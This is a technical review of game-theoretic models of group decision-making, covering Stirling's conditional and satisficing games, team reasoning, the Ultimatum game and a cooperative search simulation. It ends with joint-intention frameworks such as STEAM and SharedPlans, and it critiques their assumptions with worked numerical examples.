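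The additional rankings can change the group's ranking. Suppose $X_1$ gives 0.5 to each of two rooms. If $X_2$ wants to be in whichever room $X_1$ wants, the two ways of being together score 0.5 each and the two ways of being apart score zero. If $X_2$ wants to be in the other room, these scores are reversed. In both cases each agent's individual scores are 0.5 for each room, so those scores alone don't determine the group's ranking.

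This supports a narrower version of Stirling's 2002 claim, namely that a group interest need not be a function of rankings that each member settled separately beforehand. But it doesn't show that standard theory fails to capture the difference between these two pairs of agents. "In the same room" describes what the agents do, so an ordinary utility function for $X_2$ could depend on it.

### Whether ordinary games can do the same

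Game theorists already have ways to make one agent's utility depend on another's preferences. In 1967 Harsanyi introduced types for games in which players don't know one another's payoffs. A player's type records its private information, including what it wants, and a player's utility may depend on everyone's type. If $t_1$ is the profile that $X_1$ likes best, a designer can set

$$u_2(a, t_1) = u_{2|1}(a \mid t_1),$$

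and any conditional utility becomes part of an ordinary game. If $X_2$ doesn't know $t_1$, it weights the possibilities by their probabilities and maximises its expected utility as usual.

The economist David Levine published a model of this kind in 1998. With two players, each adds a share of the other's payoff to its own, and the share depends on how altruistic both of them are:

$$v_1 = x_1 + \frac{k_1 + \lambda k_2}{1 + \lambda}\, x_2.$$

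Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the material payoffs, $k_1$ and $k_2$ measure each player's altruism, and $\lambda$ measures how much a player cares about the other's altruism. In the Prisoner's Dilemma in dollars, with $\lambda = 1$ and $k_1 = 0.4$, $X_1$ gives $X_2$'s payoff a weight of 0.6 if $k_2 = 0.8$. $X_1$ then stays silent, since silence is better at any weight above one half. If $X_2$ is selfish, with $k_2 = 0$, the weight is 0.2 and $X_1$ confesses. $X_1$ is an ordinary maximiser whose preferences over outcomes depend on what $X_2$ cares about.

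Psychological games, which John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced in 1989, let payoffs depend on beliefs as well. For example, a player may feel guilty about confessing only if it thinks the other player expected it to stay silent. Stirling and Tummolini still class psychological games and team reasoning as categorical, because the players start with fixed and unconditional preferences. In *Modeling Norm-Governed Communities with Conditional Games*, Ross, Stirling and Tummolini (2024) associate types with "mindreading", in which people infer one another's settled preferences. They intend conditional games to model "mindshaping", the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's term for the ways people bring their beliefs and preferences into line with one another's.

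This is a real difference between theories of how people come to want things, but whether it matters to a programmer is less clear. A conditional utility is also a fixed table that someone writes in advance. The agent looks up a row when it learns what another agent wants.

The two approaches do weight the rows differently. In the car example, $X_1$ likes a foreign convertible best. In a game with types, if $X_2$ knows this, it uses only that row of its table and is indifferent between manufacturers. Stirling's calculation gives the row a weight of 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.6 over favourites that $X_1$ doesn't have. This treats $X_1$'s utilities as probabilities about what it wants, which might suit a designer who is unsure but makes little sense when everyone knows what $X_1$ wants. The simpler method also leads to the same car as Stirling's compromise, a green foreign convertible,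 because $X_1$ wants a foreign convertible, $X_2$ doesn't mind, and $X_3$ wants green.

A game with types has no group ranking, however, while Stirling's network provides one and shows clearly who influences whom. The ranking is useful only if the designer has a good reason for the utilities chosen, and there can be many of them. If every agent cares about all three features of the car, each has eight possible cars to consider. $X_1$ then needs 8 utilities, $X_2$ needs 8 for each of $X_1$'s 8 possible favourites, or 64, and $X_3$ needs 8 for each of the 64 pairs of favourites, or 512. The total is 584, compared with $4 + 8 + 8 = 20$ in the example above.

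Stirling notes that 20 is even fewer than the 24 numbers that three categorical utilities would need, although those 24 allow every agent to have a view about every feature, which the 20 do not. A sparse network still saves a great deal in bigger groups. With ten agents and two actions each, an agent that responds to the full wishes of the other nine needs $2^{100}$ numbers, about $10^{30}$. If each agent cares only about its own action and responds to at most two others' wishes about their own actions, the whole group needs at most 80 numbers.

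The simplification also takes away some of what made the theory distinctive. $X_3$'s taste in colour depends on the model that $X_1$ wants to choose and the manufacturer that $X_2$ wants to choose. Since those agents control these features, they will usually choose what they want, and an ordinary utility function could represent $X_3$'s preference for green on convertibles. Ross and colleagues use this special case, in which each agent ranks only its own actions, given the actions that others are considering. Such rankings are much closer to standard theory than preferences that depend on another agent's whole ranking.

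### Hofmeyr and Ross on team reasoning

Hofmeyr and Ross argue that conditional games generalise Bacharach's team reasoning. A network of conditional utilities can represent influence whether or not the agents deliberate. The theory gives a ranking for the group and for each member, and it uses standard solution concepts. Their argument centres on Stirling's "consensus choice", a profile that has the highest group score and in which each agent's action has that agent's highest individual score. Bacharach requires a team to adopt any ranking its members share, and Hofmeyr and Ross regard this requirement as a special case.

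The first example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent divides its utility between mutual silence ($\alpha$), exploiting a silent partner ($\beta$) and mutual confession (the rest), and gives none to being exploited. $X_1$'s utility is categorical, meaning that it doesn't depend on $X_2$'s preferences. If $X_1$ most prefers mutual silence or mutual confession, $X_2$ puts all its utility on that same outcome. Otherwise, $X_2$ keeps its own division.

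In the numerical example, $X_1$ has $\alpha_1 = 0.6$ and $\beta_1 = 0.3$, while $X_2$ has $\alpha_2 = 0.3$ and $\beta_2 = 0.6$ and would exploit its partner without $X_1$'s influence. With that influence, $X_2$'s utility is $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.69$ for mutual silence and $0.3 \times 0.6 = 0.18$ for exploiting $X_1$, so it now prefers to cooperate. Mutual silence becomes a Nash equilibrium, although mutual confession remains one too.

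But mutual silence is an equilibrium here only if $\alpha_1$ is at least as large as $\beta_1$, meaning that $X_1$ already likes mutual silence at least as much as exploiting $X_2$. In a Prisoner's Dilemma $X_1$ would rather exploit $X_2$, and then nothing in $X_2$'s conditional utility can make mutual silence an equilibrium. Hofmeyr and Ross accept that influence turns the game into an assurance game, like the Stag Hunt, and that it is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. They also say that mutual silence is a consensus choice whenever $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$ for both agents, but their formulas also require $\alpha_1$ to be at least one half, because $X_1$'s individual score is $\alpha_1$ for silence and $1 - \alpha_1$ for confession. With $\alpha_1 = 0.4$ and $\beta_1 = 0.3$, for example, $X_1$'s individual score is higher for confession.

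In Hi-Lo, $X_1$ assigns $\alpha_1$ to both choosing High and a smaller $\beta_1$ to both choosing Low, and $X_2$ adopts whichever of these outcomes $X_1$ prefers. Both outcomes are still Nash equilibria, but only High is a consensus choice. Hofmeyr and Ross conclude that the theory passes Bacharach's main test, but it does so by adding a rule for choosing between equilibria, as Harsanyi and Selten did with their axiom. High was also already the consensus choice when both players had categorical utilities, so influence doesn't explain why High is selected.

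High wins because, when $X_1$ has a categorical utility, its individual score for an action is the sum of its utilities over everything its partner might do. The score therefore ranks actions by their expected utility against a partner who chooses at random. In the Stag Hunt, this rule leads to the wrong equilibrium. Aumann's payoffs add up to 24 for each hunter, so $X_1$ has an individual score of $9/24$ for stag and $15/24$ for hare. Because $X_1$'s utility is categorical, $X_2$'s conditional utilities have no effect on these scores. Hunting stag together therefore cannot be a consensus choice, although a team reasoner would choose it.

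Conditional games can therefore represent some teams that Bacharach's theory leaves out, such as a group that follows a cooperative leader without comparing plans. But team reasoning is not a special case of conditional games, because the two can give different answers when the players' payoffs are the same.

### When influence runs both ways

Acyclicity is a severe restriction for cooperative groups, whose members often influence one another. Hofmeyr and Ross think Bayes's rule makes it less severe, because one can use it to calculate how $X_1$'s preferences vary with $X_2$'s even when the arrow runs from $X_1$ to $X_2$. In the car example, $X_1$'s score for a convertible is 0.5. Given that $X_2$ wants a foreign car, the score rises to $0.27/0.51$, or about 0.53. $X_2$'s preference is evidence about $X_1$'s, as a wet street is evidence that it has rained, but $X_1$ fixed its utility without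 considering $X_2$, so the new score can't measure $X_2$'s influence.

Later versions of the theory allow influence in both directions. *Social influence diffusion and coordinated decision making on networks* (Stirling and Tummolini, 2017) covers networks with and without cycles. Ross and Stirling developed the cyclic case in 2021 using Markov chains, in which each state depends only on the one before. $X_1$ adjusts to $X_2$, $X_2$ adjusts to the new $X_1$, and so on. If every possible starting preference gives some weight to every option after enough rounds, the utilities settle at fixed values.

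Suppose two robots each prefer room A or room B to some degree. $X_1$ gives A a utility of 0.8 if $X_2$ wants A and 0.4 if $X_2$ wants B. $X_2$ gives A a utility of 0.7 if $X_1$ wants A and 0.1 if $X_1$ wants B. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are their settled utilities for A, then

$$x_1 = 0.4 + 0.4x_2, \qquad x_2 = 0.1 + 0.6x_1,$$

so $x_1$ is about 0.58 and $x_2$ about 0.45. $X_1$ ends up preferring A and $X_2$ ends up preferring B. Influence has settled their preferences without bringing them to agree, even though each likes a room more when the other wants it.

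The robots reach the same values whatever preferences they start with. If $X_1$ initially wants only A, its utility for A falls from 1 to 0.68 after one round of mutual influence and to about 0.60 after two. If it initially wants only B, its utility for A rises from 0 to 0.44 and then to about 0.55. This is convenient for calculation, but it means that the result depends only on how the robots respond to each other. A designer who wants a robot's own sensor readings to keep some weight would have to build that into its responses.

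Ross, Stirling and Tummolini extended the theory again in 2023 to choices under risk, including those of agents that don't maximise expected utility. They also simulated groups in which influence drives subgroups apart. In 2024, Ross and colleagues simulated groups of four agents that repeatedly choose to contribute 50, 25 or 0 dollars to a common fund. The norm is to contribute 25, and the agents differ in how much they mind breaking it. In some groups, each agent's sensitivity to the norm stays fixed, as in an earlier model by Erik Kimbrough and Alexander Vostroknutov. In others, it occasionally changes when the agents influence one another.

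Over 100 runs of 50 stages, one setting produced 126 instances of compliance without mutual influence and 4,653 with it. The size of this increase depends strongly on the multipliers chosen. In that setting, an agent multiplies its sensitivity by 3 when it considers complying and supposes that the others will comply, and by 0.5 when it considers giving more or less than the norm. When the lower multiplier was 1 instead, mutual influence raised compliance only from 105 instances to 147. When the higher multiplier was reduced towards 2.2, the increase almost disappeared. Ross and colleagues call the simulation a proof of concept, not a general result. It shows that their method can represent a group whose members strengthen one another's respect for a norm, but this strengthening is built into the multipliers.

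They also say that the theory isn't useful for games with a sequence of moves if the solution requires fixed preferences over the outcomes. They recommend using a conditional game to find the preferences a group settles on, then "freezing" those preferences and checking whether the result is an equilibrium of a standard game. Social influence therefore explains where the agents' utilities come from, but the agents are still individually rational and choose best replies once they have those utilities.

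## Options good enough for the group and for each member

In 2002, Stirling proposed satisficing games, which replace the best-reply rule. Each agent keeps every option it considers good enough, the group does the same for joint plans, and the agents negotiate if no plan is good enough for both the group and every agent.

Archibald and colleagues argue that maximising leaves too little room for agreement. It usually picks a single option, and the group's best plan is often not the best for each member. If several options are good enough for each party, some plan is more likely to suit everyone.

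### Two scores for every option

An agent scores each option $x$ twice. Its selectability, $p_S(x)$, measures how well it achieves the goal, whatever it costs. Its rejectability, $p_R(x)$, measures how much it uses up of a resource such as money, energy or safety, whatever it achieves. Neither score can be negative, and each adds up to 1 over all the options. The agent's satisficing set is

$$\Sigma_q = \{x : p_S(x) \ge q\, p_R(x)\},$$

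where $q$ is usually 1 or less and a higher $q$ is a stricter standard.

The test comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory of belief, in which an inquirer keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least $q$ times the value of ruling it out. In an example from Archibald and colleagues, a set of symptoms has an 80 per cent chance of being caused by indigestion, 10 per cent by food poisoning and 10 per cent by an ulcer. The ulcer would be by far the most important to know about, so ruling it out has the lowest value, 0.0625, compared with 0.3125 for food poisoning and 0.625 for indigestion. At $q = 1$ the inquirer keeps indigestion and the ulcer but drops food poisoning, although it is as likely as the ulcer. Stirling replaces probability with effectiveness, and the value of ruling out a hypothesis with the resources saved by rejecting an option.

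Archibald and colleagues also describe a buyer choosing among five cars. The buyer measures each car's effectiveness by adding its points for performance and reliability, then compares that effectiveness with the car's cost.

| Car | Performance and reliability | Cost | Selectability | Rejectability | Good enough at $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 0.133 | 0.067 | Yes |
| B | 8 | 5 | 0.267 | 0.333 | No |
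| C | 6 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.133 | Yes |
| D | 6 | 3 | 0.200 | 0.200 | Yes |
| E | 6 | 4 | 0.200 | 0.267 | No |

The buyer can also drop D, since C is as effective and costs less. That leaves A, which is cheaper, and C, which is more effective. The buyer needs another rule to choose between them.

### How this differs from Simon's satisficing

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word "satisficing" in the 1950s. In *Satisficing and Maximizing*, a review of a book of the same name, Couto explains that Simon thought people generally lack the information and mental capacity to identify the best alternative. In his version, a person sets an aspiration level and stops searching once they find an option that meets it. For example, a robot low on charge might take the first dock it finds within 50 metres.

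Stirling and Moon object that it is hard to choose a sensible aspiration level without first finding out what the best option would achieve, which is the work satisficing was supposed to save. In a group, what one agent should settle for may also depend on what the others will settle for. Stirling and Moon prefer to compare an option's benefits with its costs, a test they call "intrinsic" because it requires no comparison with anything else.

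The scaling undermines this claim. Since each score adds up to 1 over all the options, a car passes at $q = 1$ exactly when its ratio of benefit to cost is at least the ratio of total benefit to total cost for all the cars. In the example, the totals are 30 and 15, so a car needs two points of benefit for every point of cost. Suppose the dealer adds a bad sixth car with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 15. The totals become 32 and 30, and all five original cars are now good enough, including B and E.

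An agent with $q$ at or below 1 can never conclude that all its options are bad, because $p_S$ and $p_R$ each sum to 1 over the options. If every option failed, adding up $p_S(x) < q\,p_R(x)$ would give $1 < q$. Simon's robot, by contrast, can find that no dock is close enough and keep looking. Stirling and Moon suggest combining the two methods by stopping the search at the first option that passes their test, but the agent would need the totals for all the options before it could test any of them.

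### The group's set and the compromise set

With several agents, Stirling divides each agent into a "selecting self", which cares about effectiveness, and a "rejecting self", which cares about cost. The selves can influence one another as agents do in a conditional game, and the same product rule gives every action profile $a$ a joint selectability $p_S(a)$ and a joint rejectability $p_R(a)$. An agent's scores for its own action are sums of the joint scores over everything the others might do. With two agents,

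$$p_{S_1}(a_1) = \sum_{a_2} p_S(a_1, a_2), \qquad p_{R_1}(a_1) = \sum_{a_2} p_R(a_1, a_2).$$

The group's satisficing set $\Sigma_G$ contains the profiles that pass the test on the joint scores. Each member's set $\Sigma_i$ contains the actions that pass on its own scores. The compromise set contains the profiles that pass every test:

$$C = (\Sigma_1 \times \dots \times \Sigma_n) \cap \Sigma_G.$$

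Even when agents don't influence one another, a group can accept a pair of actions that one member finds unacceptable, because one member's large surplus of selectability over rejectability can make up for another's shortfall. Suppose $X_1$'s action has a selectability of 0.6 and a rejectability of 0.3, while $X_2$'s has 0.4 and 0.5. At $q = 1$, $X_2$ rejects its action, but the group accepts the pair, since the joint selectability is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ and the joint rejectability is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Stirling and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they say that, without influence, the group's set consists of all combinations of actions that are acceptable to the members.

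Stirling and colleagues also give an example with an empty compromise set. $X_1$ chooses A or B, and $X_2$ chooses C or D.

| Profile | Joint selectability | Joint rejectability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| A, D | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.33 |
| B, C | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.50 |
| B, D | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

At $q = 1$, the group accepts A with D and B with C. $X_1$ accepts A, with scores of 0.68 and 0.60, and rejects B, with 0.32 and 0.40. $X_2$ accepts C, with 0.58 and 0.50, and rejects D, with 0.42 and 0.50. The only profile acceptable to both members is A with C, which the group rejects.

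### The negotiation theorem

Stirling and his coauthors prove that when the group's $q$ is no higher than a member's, every action that is good enough for that member belongs to at least one profile that is good enough for the group.

To prove this for $X_1$, suppose that the group rejects every profile containing $a_1$. Then $p_S(a_1, a_2) < q\,p_R(a_1, a_2)$ for every $a_2$. Summing over $a_2$ gives $p_{S_1}(a_1) < q\,p_{R_1}(a_1)$, so $a_1$ is not good enough for $X_1$. The proof is the same for a larger group if $a_2$ stands for the actions of everyone else.

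Stirling and Moon say that every member therefore has "a seat at the negotiating table". The theorem guarantees very little beyond that, because the profile may require other members to do things they reject. In the example, $X_1$ accepts action A, but the group accepts A only together with D, which $X_2$ rejects.

If the compromise set is empty, the agents can lower $q$ in small steps until the set contains a profile. Stirling and colleagues treat the size of the reduction as a measure of how much the agents had to compromise. In the later version by Archibald and colleagues, the group and each agent have separate values of $q$, and the outcome of the example depends on which of these is lowered.

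| Whose $q$ falls from 1 | Level needed for agreement | Compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, including the group's | 0.93 | A, C |
| Only $X_1$'s | 0.80 | B, C |
| Only $X_2$'s | 0.84 | A, D |

When everyone's $q$ falls together, the group in effect gives way, since both members keep the actions they already accepted. If the group's standard stays at 1, each member can keep its preferred action only if the other yields, so each has a reason to hold out. If both do, they reach an impasse. The theory has no rule for who should yield. If each agent chose its own $q$ strategically, the designer would again have to solve a game between individual maximisers.

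A designer who controls all the agents can avoid this by lowering every $q$ at the same rate. The agents are then certain to agree eventually, because at $q = 0$ every option is good enough for everyone. An agent can refuse to lower its $q$ below some limit, but then agreement is no longer certain.

### The axiom against sure sacrifice

Archibald and colleagues adopt an axiom called social coherence, under which the group must not require any member or subgroup to give up its own welfare in all circumstances for the group's benefit. Formally, if a member scores one action at least as high as another, the others must be able to act so that the group also scores the first action at least as high as the second. This axiom is much like freedom from subjugation in conditional games, and the joint scores satisfy it because each member's scores are sums of the group's scores.

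The circumstance in which a member gets its way need never arise. Suppose one robot can recharge or patrol while another rests or searches, and the joint selectabilities are:

| | Second robot rests | Second robot searches |
|---|---|---|
| First robot recharges | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| First robot patrols | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The first robot's own scores are 0.55 for recharging and 0.45 for patrolling. If the second robot always searches, the group scores patrolling higher, so the first robot's preference never prevails. The axiom still holds, because the group would favour recharging if the second robot rested.

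Whether a designer should give agents even this much protection depends on what the agents are for. A bomb-disposal robot is built to take risks for others, and nobody is wronged if it always takes them. A program that bargains on a person's behalf should have much more protection than this axiom provides.

### The Ultimatum game

In the Ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If both players are selfish and choose best replies at every stage, the proposer makes the smallest possible offer and the responder accepts. But people often make fair offers and refuse unfair ones.

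Archibald and colleagues use a version with only two offers, high and low. The proposer has a greed index $\tau$ and the responder an indignation index $\delta$, both between 0 and 1. The proposer's selectability is $\tau$ for the low offer and $1 - \tau$ for the high one. Its rejectability is $\tau(1 - \delta)$ for the high offer and $1 - \tau(1 - \delta)$ for the low one, so the high offer has a small rejectability if the responder is easily offended.

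After a high offer, the responder puts all its selectability on accepting. After a low offer, it puts $\delta$ on refusing and $1 - \delta$ on accepting. Weighting these by the proposer's own selectabilities gives the responder an overall selectability for accepting of

$$(1 - \tau) \times 1 + \tau(1 - \delta) = 1 - \tau\delta.$$

Its rejectability for accepting is $\tau\delta$, and the two scores for refusing are the other way round. With greed at 0.6 and $q = 1$, the selectability and rejectability of each action are:

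| Action | Indignation 0.7 | Indignation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| High offer | 0.40, 0.18 | 0.40, 0.48 |
| Low offer | 0.60, 0.82 | 0.60, 0.52 |
| Accept | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| Refuse | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.12, 0.88 |

When indignation is 0.7, only the high offer is good enough for the proposer, and only accepting is good enough for the responder. An accepted high offer is also good enough for the group, with scores of 0.40 and 0.076, so it is the compromise. When indignation is 0.2, only the low offer is good enough for the proposer. Either offer is good enough for the group if the responder accepts it, so the compromise is an accepted low offer. At this level of greed, the proposer switches from the low offer to the high one when indignation passes one third.

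If indignation rises to 0.9, the proposer still makes the high offer, but the responder refuses it because its selectability for accepting is now 0.46 and its rejectability is 0.54. The group rejects this outcome, and the compromise set is empty. Archibald and colleagues attribute the refusal to unreasonable indignation. Yet the responder can see the offer before it answers, and after a high offer it puts all its selectability on accepting. It refuses only because its overall score still counts the low offer that the proposer was tempted to make.

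None of the scores includes the size of either offer. If the high offer is half the money, the model's answer is the same whether the low offer is 1 per cent or 45 per cent, unless someone changes the indices. By contrast, Fehr and Schmidt's formula predicts that a responder with $\alpha = 1$ will refuse anything below a third of the money.

An ordinary selfish proposer can also behave like the one in the example. Suppose it can offer 50 or 10 per cent, and the responder refuses low offers with probability $\delta$. The high offer leaves the proposer 0.5, while the low offer has an expected value of $0.9(1 - \delta)$, which is 0.27 when $\delta$ is 0.7 and 0.72 when $\delta$ is 0.2. The proposer therefore makes the high offer when $\delta$ is 0.7 and the low offer when it is 0.2, but its calculation does take account of the amounts.

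Archibald and colleagues say that their model makes specific predictions, though they don't claim that it represents human behaviour. If the indices are not fixed in advance, the model can fit all three common outcomes: a high offer accepted, a low offer accepted and a low offer refused. It could predict a person's behaviour if researchers measured that person's greed or indignation in one setting and used the same value in another, but Archibald and colleagues do not do this.

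Stirling and colleagues' satisficing version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has the same weakness. One index measures the prisoners' tendency to go their separate ways, and another measures their willingness to risk a long sentence in the hope of cooperating. If the first is 0.1, the prisoners stay silent when the second is 0.4 and confess when it is 0.3. Raising the payoff for confessing alone from 4 to 10 doesn't change what they do unless the designer also adjusts the indices.

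Archibald and colleagues base another objection to imposing fairness from outside on the axiom against sure sacrifice. If the group always ranked the high offer above the low one, whatever the responder did, a proposer who preferred the low offer could never get its way. But a designer of bargaining programs may want such a rule, and it is hard to see why a preference for unfair offers should ever have to prevail.

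### A search team that must stay in contact

In the network search that Archibald and colleagues simulated, agents could relay messages, so the team could stay in contact even when some members were out of range of each other. At each step, an agent could stay where it was or move to a neighbouring node.

An agent's selectability gave an unvisited neighbouring node five times the weight of a visited one. If the agent had no unvisited neighbours, selectability was higher for moves that led towards the nearest unvisited node. The agent's rejectability rose steeply for moves that took it further from its nearest teammate or beyond half the communication range. The group's selectability counted the different nodes a joint move would reach, and counted unvisited ones twice. The group's rejectability was 1 for joint moves that broke contact and 0 for all others, so the group accepted every joint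 move that kept the team in contact.

If no joint move suited the group and all its members, the agents lowered their $q$ values. If several did, they kept those with the highest group selectability. They broke any remaining ties by the preferences of the agent with the most unvisited nodes within reach, then those of the next agent, and so on.

For the main test, Archibald and colleagues placed 100 nodes at random in a 25-by-25-unit square and linked each to its four nearest neighbours. The agents all started from one node near the centre. The baseline was a single agent that could start at any node, using a conventional search program that ran for 30 minutes of computing time from each one. The results are averages over ten networks.

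| Searchers | Communication range | Nodes visited per agent | Distance per agent | Distance efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five satisficing agents | 2 | 40 | 17.3 | 50% |
| Three satisficing agents | 3 | 52 | 21.5 | 67% |
| One satisficing agent | None needed | 121 | 46.3 | 94% |
| Baseline, one agent | None needed | 111 | 43.5 | 100% |

Distance efficiency compares the distance each agent travelled with an equal share of the baseline's distance. For five agents, that share is 8.7, about half of the 17.3 they actually travelled. Each of the five went a little over a third as far as the single satisficing agent, so the team would finish much sooner, but together they covered nearly twice the distance. Archibald and colleagues attribute the lost efficiency to the shared starting point, the need to stay close together and the agents that had to wait at central nodes to relay messages.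 (The distances cannot be in the units of the square, where a tour of 100 random points would normally be well over 100 units long, but the percentages do not depend on the units.)

The single satisficing agent did well, coming within about 6 per cent of a program that used far more computing time. For the teams, however, the comparison is weak evidence about satisficing. The baseline had no teammates and no need to stay in contact, so the gap mostly reflects the effect of working as a team that must stay in contact. Archibald and colleagues did not test any other method for controlling a team. They rightly point out that finding the best complete plan would take too long, but they could have compared their agents with ones that chose, at every step, the joint move that reached the most new nodes without breaking contact.

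An individual maximiser could use the same group score as its utility, with a penalty large enough to rule out breaking contact. Such agents would probably behave much like the satisficing team, because the team's tie-breaking rule also maximises the group's score among the moves that remain. The members' own standards make a difference only when they exclude the move with the highest group score.

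Archibald and colleagues were most impressed by a behaviour they had not programmed directly. In one run, an agent turned back to an area with nothing left to explore so that it could relay messages between two others, which then went on searching. No one had assigned it this role, but the designers had made contact a condition of every joint move, so when two agents moved apart, another had to stay between them. A team of maximisers under the same condition could also produce relays.

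The simulation also departs from the theory it is meant to illustrate. Archibald and colleagues require the group's preferences to come from the influences among its members, but in the simulation they wrote separate scores for the group and the individuals. No agent's preferences depended on another's. And since an agent's scores were not sums of the group's, the negotiation theorem did not apply.

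### Who sets the scores

A designer who uses a common payoff has to decide how good each outcome is for the team, while a designer of a satisficing game has to supply effectiveness scores, cost scores, the influences among them and the values of $q$. As in conditional games, a sparse network of influences reduces the number of scores, but the designer still has to choose them. Stirling and Moon offer some guidelines, such as starting with the local preferences that matter and leaving out irrelevant influences, but acknowledge that there is no general procedure.

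Andrew (2005), reviewing Stirling's book *Satisficing Games and Decision Making*, says that the approach requires "many rather arbitrary choices by the analyst". He also reports the defence that this is inevitable when people model a process they barely understand, and that standard game theory is no better. He finds the case for satisficing good and would be inclined to use it in a social or economic study. The defence is reasonable for researchers who study people, but a designer of artificial agents often knows what the team is for. In the search simulation, the number of new nodes and the need for contact already described the task, and the second set of scores added choices that the task did not settle.

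Stirling and his collaborators wrote much of the early work that built on the theory, including applications to air traffic control and cooperative search. Stirling's *Theory of Conditional Games* still uses the compromise set, now alongside concordance.

Other game theorists have used "satisficing" for a more modest change to the standard model. In *Satisficing Equilibrium* (2024), agents may settle for less than a best reply. Only about 63 per cent of games have a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. But if one agent may settle for its second-best reply while all the others choose best replies, a stable outcome exists in all but a vanishing fraction of games. This is closer to Simon's idea than to Stirling's, since each agent still ranks its options by its own utility and the group needs no scores.

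## Joint commitments, norms and roles in place of utilities

Stirling's satisficing agents and the agents in his conditional games score their options. Other researchers begin with commitments, rules or roles instead. They program an agent to keep pursuing a shared goal until certain conditions hold, to avoid actions that would interfere with other agents, or to meet the standards of a particular job.

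### Joint persistent goals

Two trucks are each programmed with the goal of getting medicine to a village. The lead truck has the map, and the other carries the medicine. The lead truck, some way ahead, finds that the only bridge has collapsed, so it drops the now impossible goal and drives home by another road. The second truck still has the goal and waits at a junction for directions that never come, even though both trucks have followed their programs correctly.

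Around 1990 the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque proposed a definition of teamwork that prevents this. Two agents have a joint persistent goal to achieve $p$, for a reason $q$, if they meet three conditions:

- They mutually believe that $p$ is not yet true.
- They mutually believe that they both want $p$ to become true.
- They go on mutually believing that each has $p$ as a weak goal, until they mutually believe that $p$ is true, that $p$ can never be true, or that $q$ no longer holds.

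Mutual belief is infinitely nested, like common knowledge, but it may be false. An agent has $p$ as a weak goal if it is still trying to achieve $p$, or if it has privately concluded that $p$ is true, impossible or no longer worth pursuing and now aims to make that conclusion mutually believed.

In the convoy, $p$ is that the medicine has arrived, and $q$ might be that the village still needs it. Because $p$ must not yet be true, the trucks cannot have a joint goal to deliver medicine that they both know has arrived. Their mutual belief that they both want $p$ lets each rely on the other from the start. The last condition makes the goal persistent, since neither truck can give up without telling the other.

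The duty to tell teammates comes from the weak goal. Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, the lead truck can stop as soon as it learns that the bridge has collapsed, but it has to tell the second truck why. It has the same duty if it learns that a helicopter has already delivered the medicine, or that the village no longer needs it. If each truck instead had to keep trying to achieve $p$ until both knew it was impossible, the lead truck would have to keep driving towards the collapsed bridge.

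A joint intention is a joint persistent goal to do something together. Singh (1990) explains in *Group Intentions* that the agents must also mutually believe, until they succeed, that they are about to do it. This condition rules out reaching the result by accident.

Milind Tambe ran into similar failures in the 1990s while programming teams of simulated attack helicopters. In one run, a scout flew ahead and crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report. In another, the commander recognised that the mission was over and flew home without the others. Each pilot program had a detailed plan for its own part but no general rules for working in a team. Tambe wrote a set of such rules, called STEAM, based largely on joint intentions, and also used it for simulated football. A duty to report would have brought the whole company home with its commander, but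 it would not have helped with the scout, since a crashed helicopter can't send a message. STEAM's agents therefore also monitored whether teammates could still perform essential roles, and could reassign a role when someone failed.

Reporting everything can take a lot of time and resources, so STEAM compared what the team would lose by sending a message with what it could expect to lose by staying silent. Suppose a scout has found the road blocked and four trucks are waiting for it. Each truck will lose an hour if they don't know about the blockage, but there is a 30 per cent chance that they have already heard. Telling them saves $0.7 \times 4 = 2.8$ truck-hours on average, so the scout should send the message if the team would lose less than that by sending it.

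An individual maximiser whose utility was the team's payoff would make the same calculation and send the same message without a separate duty to do so. A scout that maximised only its own remaining charge would not send it. The duty is most useful when designers cannot work out the best communication plan in advance, which is often the case because such planning is hard.

Singh objects that agents cannot establish mutual belief if messages may get lost or arrive after an unlimited delay. When the lead truck radios that the bridge is down, it doesn't know that the message has arrived until the second truck acknowledges it. The second truck then doesn't know whether its acknowledgement has arrived, and any further reply leaves its sender with the same doubt. Practical systems have to settle for less than mutual belief, such as a high probability that a message arrives. If each transmission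 independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting lost, sending the warning three times leaves one chance in 8,000 that the second truck hears nothing.

### SharedPlans and groups with a structure

Barbara Grosz and Candace Sidner developed another account of teamwork from the study of conversation. In their account, a group has a shared plan if its members mutually believe that they have the plan and that each intends to do their part and thereby help carry it out. Grosz and Sarit Kraus extended this idea to larger projects in 1996. Their SharedPlans can be partial, so a group can start work before it has decided how to do every step or who will do it.

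Grosz and Kraus distinguish an agent's intention *to* do its own step from its intention *that* the group succeed and that its teammates be able to do their steps. An intention that others succeed doesn't commit an agent to any particular action, but gives it a reason to help and not to interfere. In the convoy, Cohen and Levesque's definition determines when the lead truck may give up and what it must report. A SharedPlan also covers who carries the medicine, who finds the route and what the trucks have yet to decide. If the second truck knows of a ford downstream, its intention that the lead truck find a way across gives it a reason to mention the ford.

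Both accounts require every member to know what the group is doing, and Singh points out that many groups don't work this way. A building team may intend to put up the roof after the walls, even though the wall crew will have left for another job by then and doesn't care about the roof. An army can have pacifist conscripts and enemy spies without changing its intentions. The United States Senate intends whatever legislation more than half its members intend, so some senators will not share its intention. Ants may not even know they belong to a group.

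Singh therefore defines a group's intentions by its internal organisation and the strategies its members follow. He builds these strategies from simple instructions: bring about or wait for a condition, do one thing after another, choose according to a condition, or repeat something while a condition holds. The roofers' strategy could be to wait until the walls are finished and then build the roof, which they can do without any beliefs about what the wall crew intends.

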